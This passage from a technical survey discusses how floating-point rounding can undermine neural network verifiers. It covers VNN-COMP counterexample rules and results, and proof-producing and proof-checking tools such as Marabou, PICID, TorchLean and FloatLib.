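Rounding inside the verifier is harder to dismiss, because a proof may depend on a very small margin. With V = x² and next x = 0.9x, V falls by only 0.00000019 at x = 0.001. If V is a network that adds and subtracts numbers near 1, a few rounding errors can be as large as that decrease. A verifier that accepts any lower bound above zero could then accept a false bound. Interval methods avoid this by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. PyRAT's developers state that their verifier is sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors. α,β-CROWN's entry in the same competition lists 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic but makes no such statement. Repeating a proof in 64-bit arithmetic and requiring a margin well above the expected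 rounding error makes a mistake less likely but does not rule it out.

### How often verifiers are wrong

The verifier competition VNN-COMP tightened its rules on rounding in 2026. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the specified limits, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted a looser version of it, and both would be correct. Now a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly, and the organizers run the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count against tools that proved the property.

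α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It had one result in the category "incorrect or missing counterexample". That problem comes from SoundnessBench, a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and Ladner and colleagues list its true answer as unknown. A false proof would have needed a valid counterexample from another tool to expose it, which would have settled the answer. The error was therefore most likely a counterexample that failed the check.

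No competitor refuted any of the 1,982 proofs. This is good evidence against frequent errors, but weaker evidence against errors in proofs with small margins, since a counterexample that exists only because of rounding may be nearly impossible to find. On LSNC-ReLU, α,β-CROWN and vibecheck both solved all 80 problems, with 68 proofs each. They share some methods, including optimized slopes, so the same mistake could affect both.

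### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can produce a proof for a simpler program to check, so that users don't have to trust the verifier itself. Marabou, the solver behind the error limits above, can produce proofs, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that its built-in checker also computes in floating point. *PICID* (2025) builds on Marabou and writes proofs in a standard format for independent checkers, and over 99 per cent of them passed. Proofs also tend to be very large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reduced their size by 37 to 82 per cent on average. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that some verifiers have to switch off optimizations while they record a proof.

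Linear bounds are well suited to checking because the checker needs only the final slopes, though finding good ones may take many gradient steps. It confirms that each pair of lines encloses its operation over the stated range, then repeats the substitutions. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) follows this approach in Lean, a programming language whose small kernel checks mathematical proofs. It includes CROWN-style bounds and treats the output of outside solvers as a certificate to check against the graph. The same graph can use real numbers, single-precision numbers or intervals, which makes the difference between them explicit. The proofs do not cover fast graphics-processor code.

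*FloatLib* (2026) provides verified floating-point arithmetic in Lean, which a proof checker could use to account for rounding. The certification covers only its software operations, not its option to use the processor's own arithmetic. The VNN-COMP organizers have a longer-term goal of requiring a proof for every "safe" answer.
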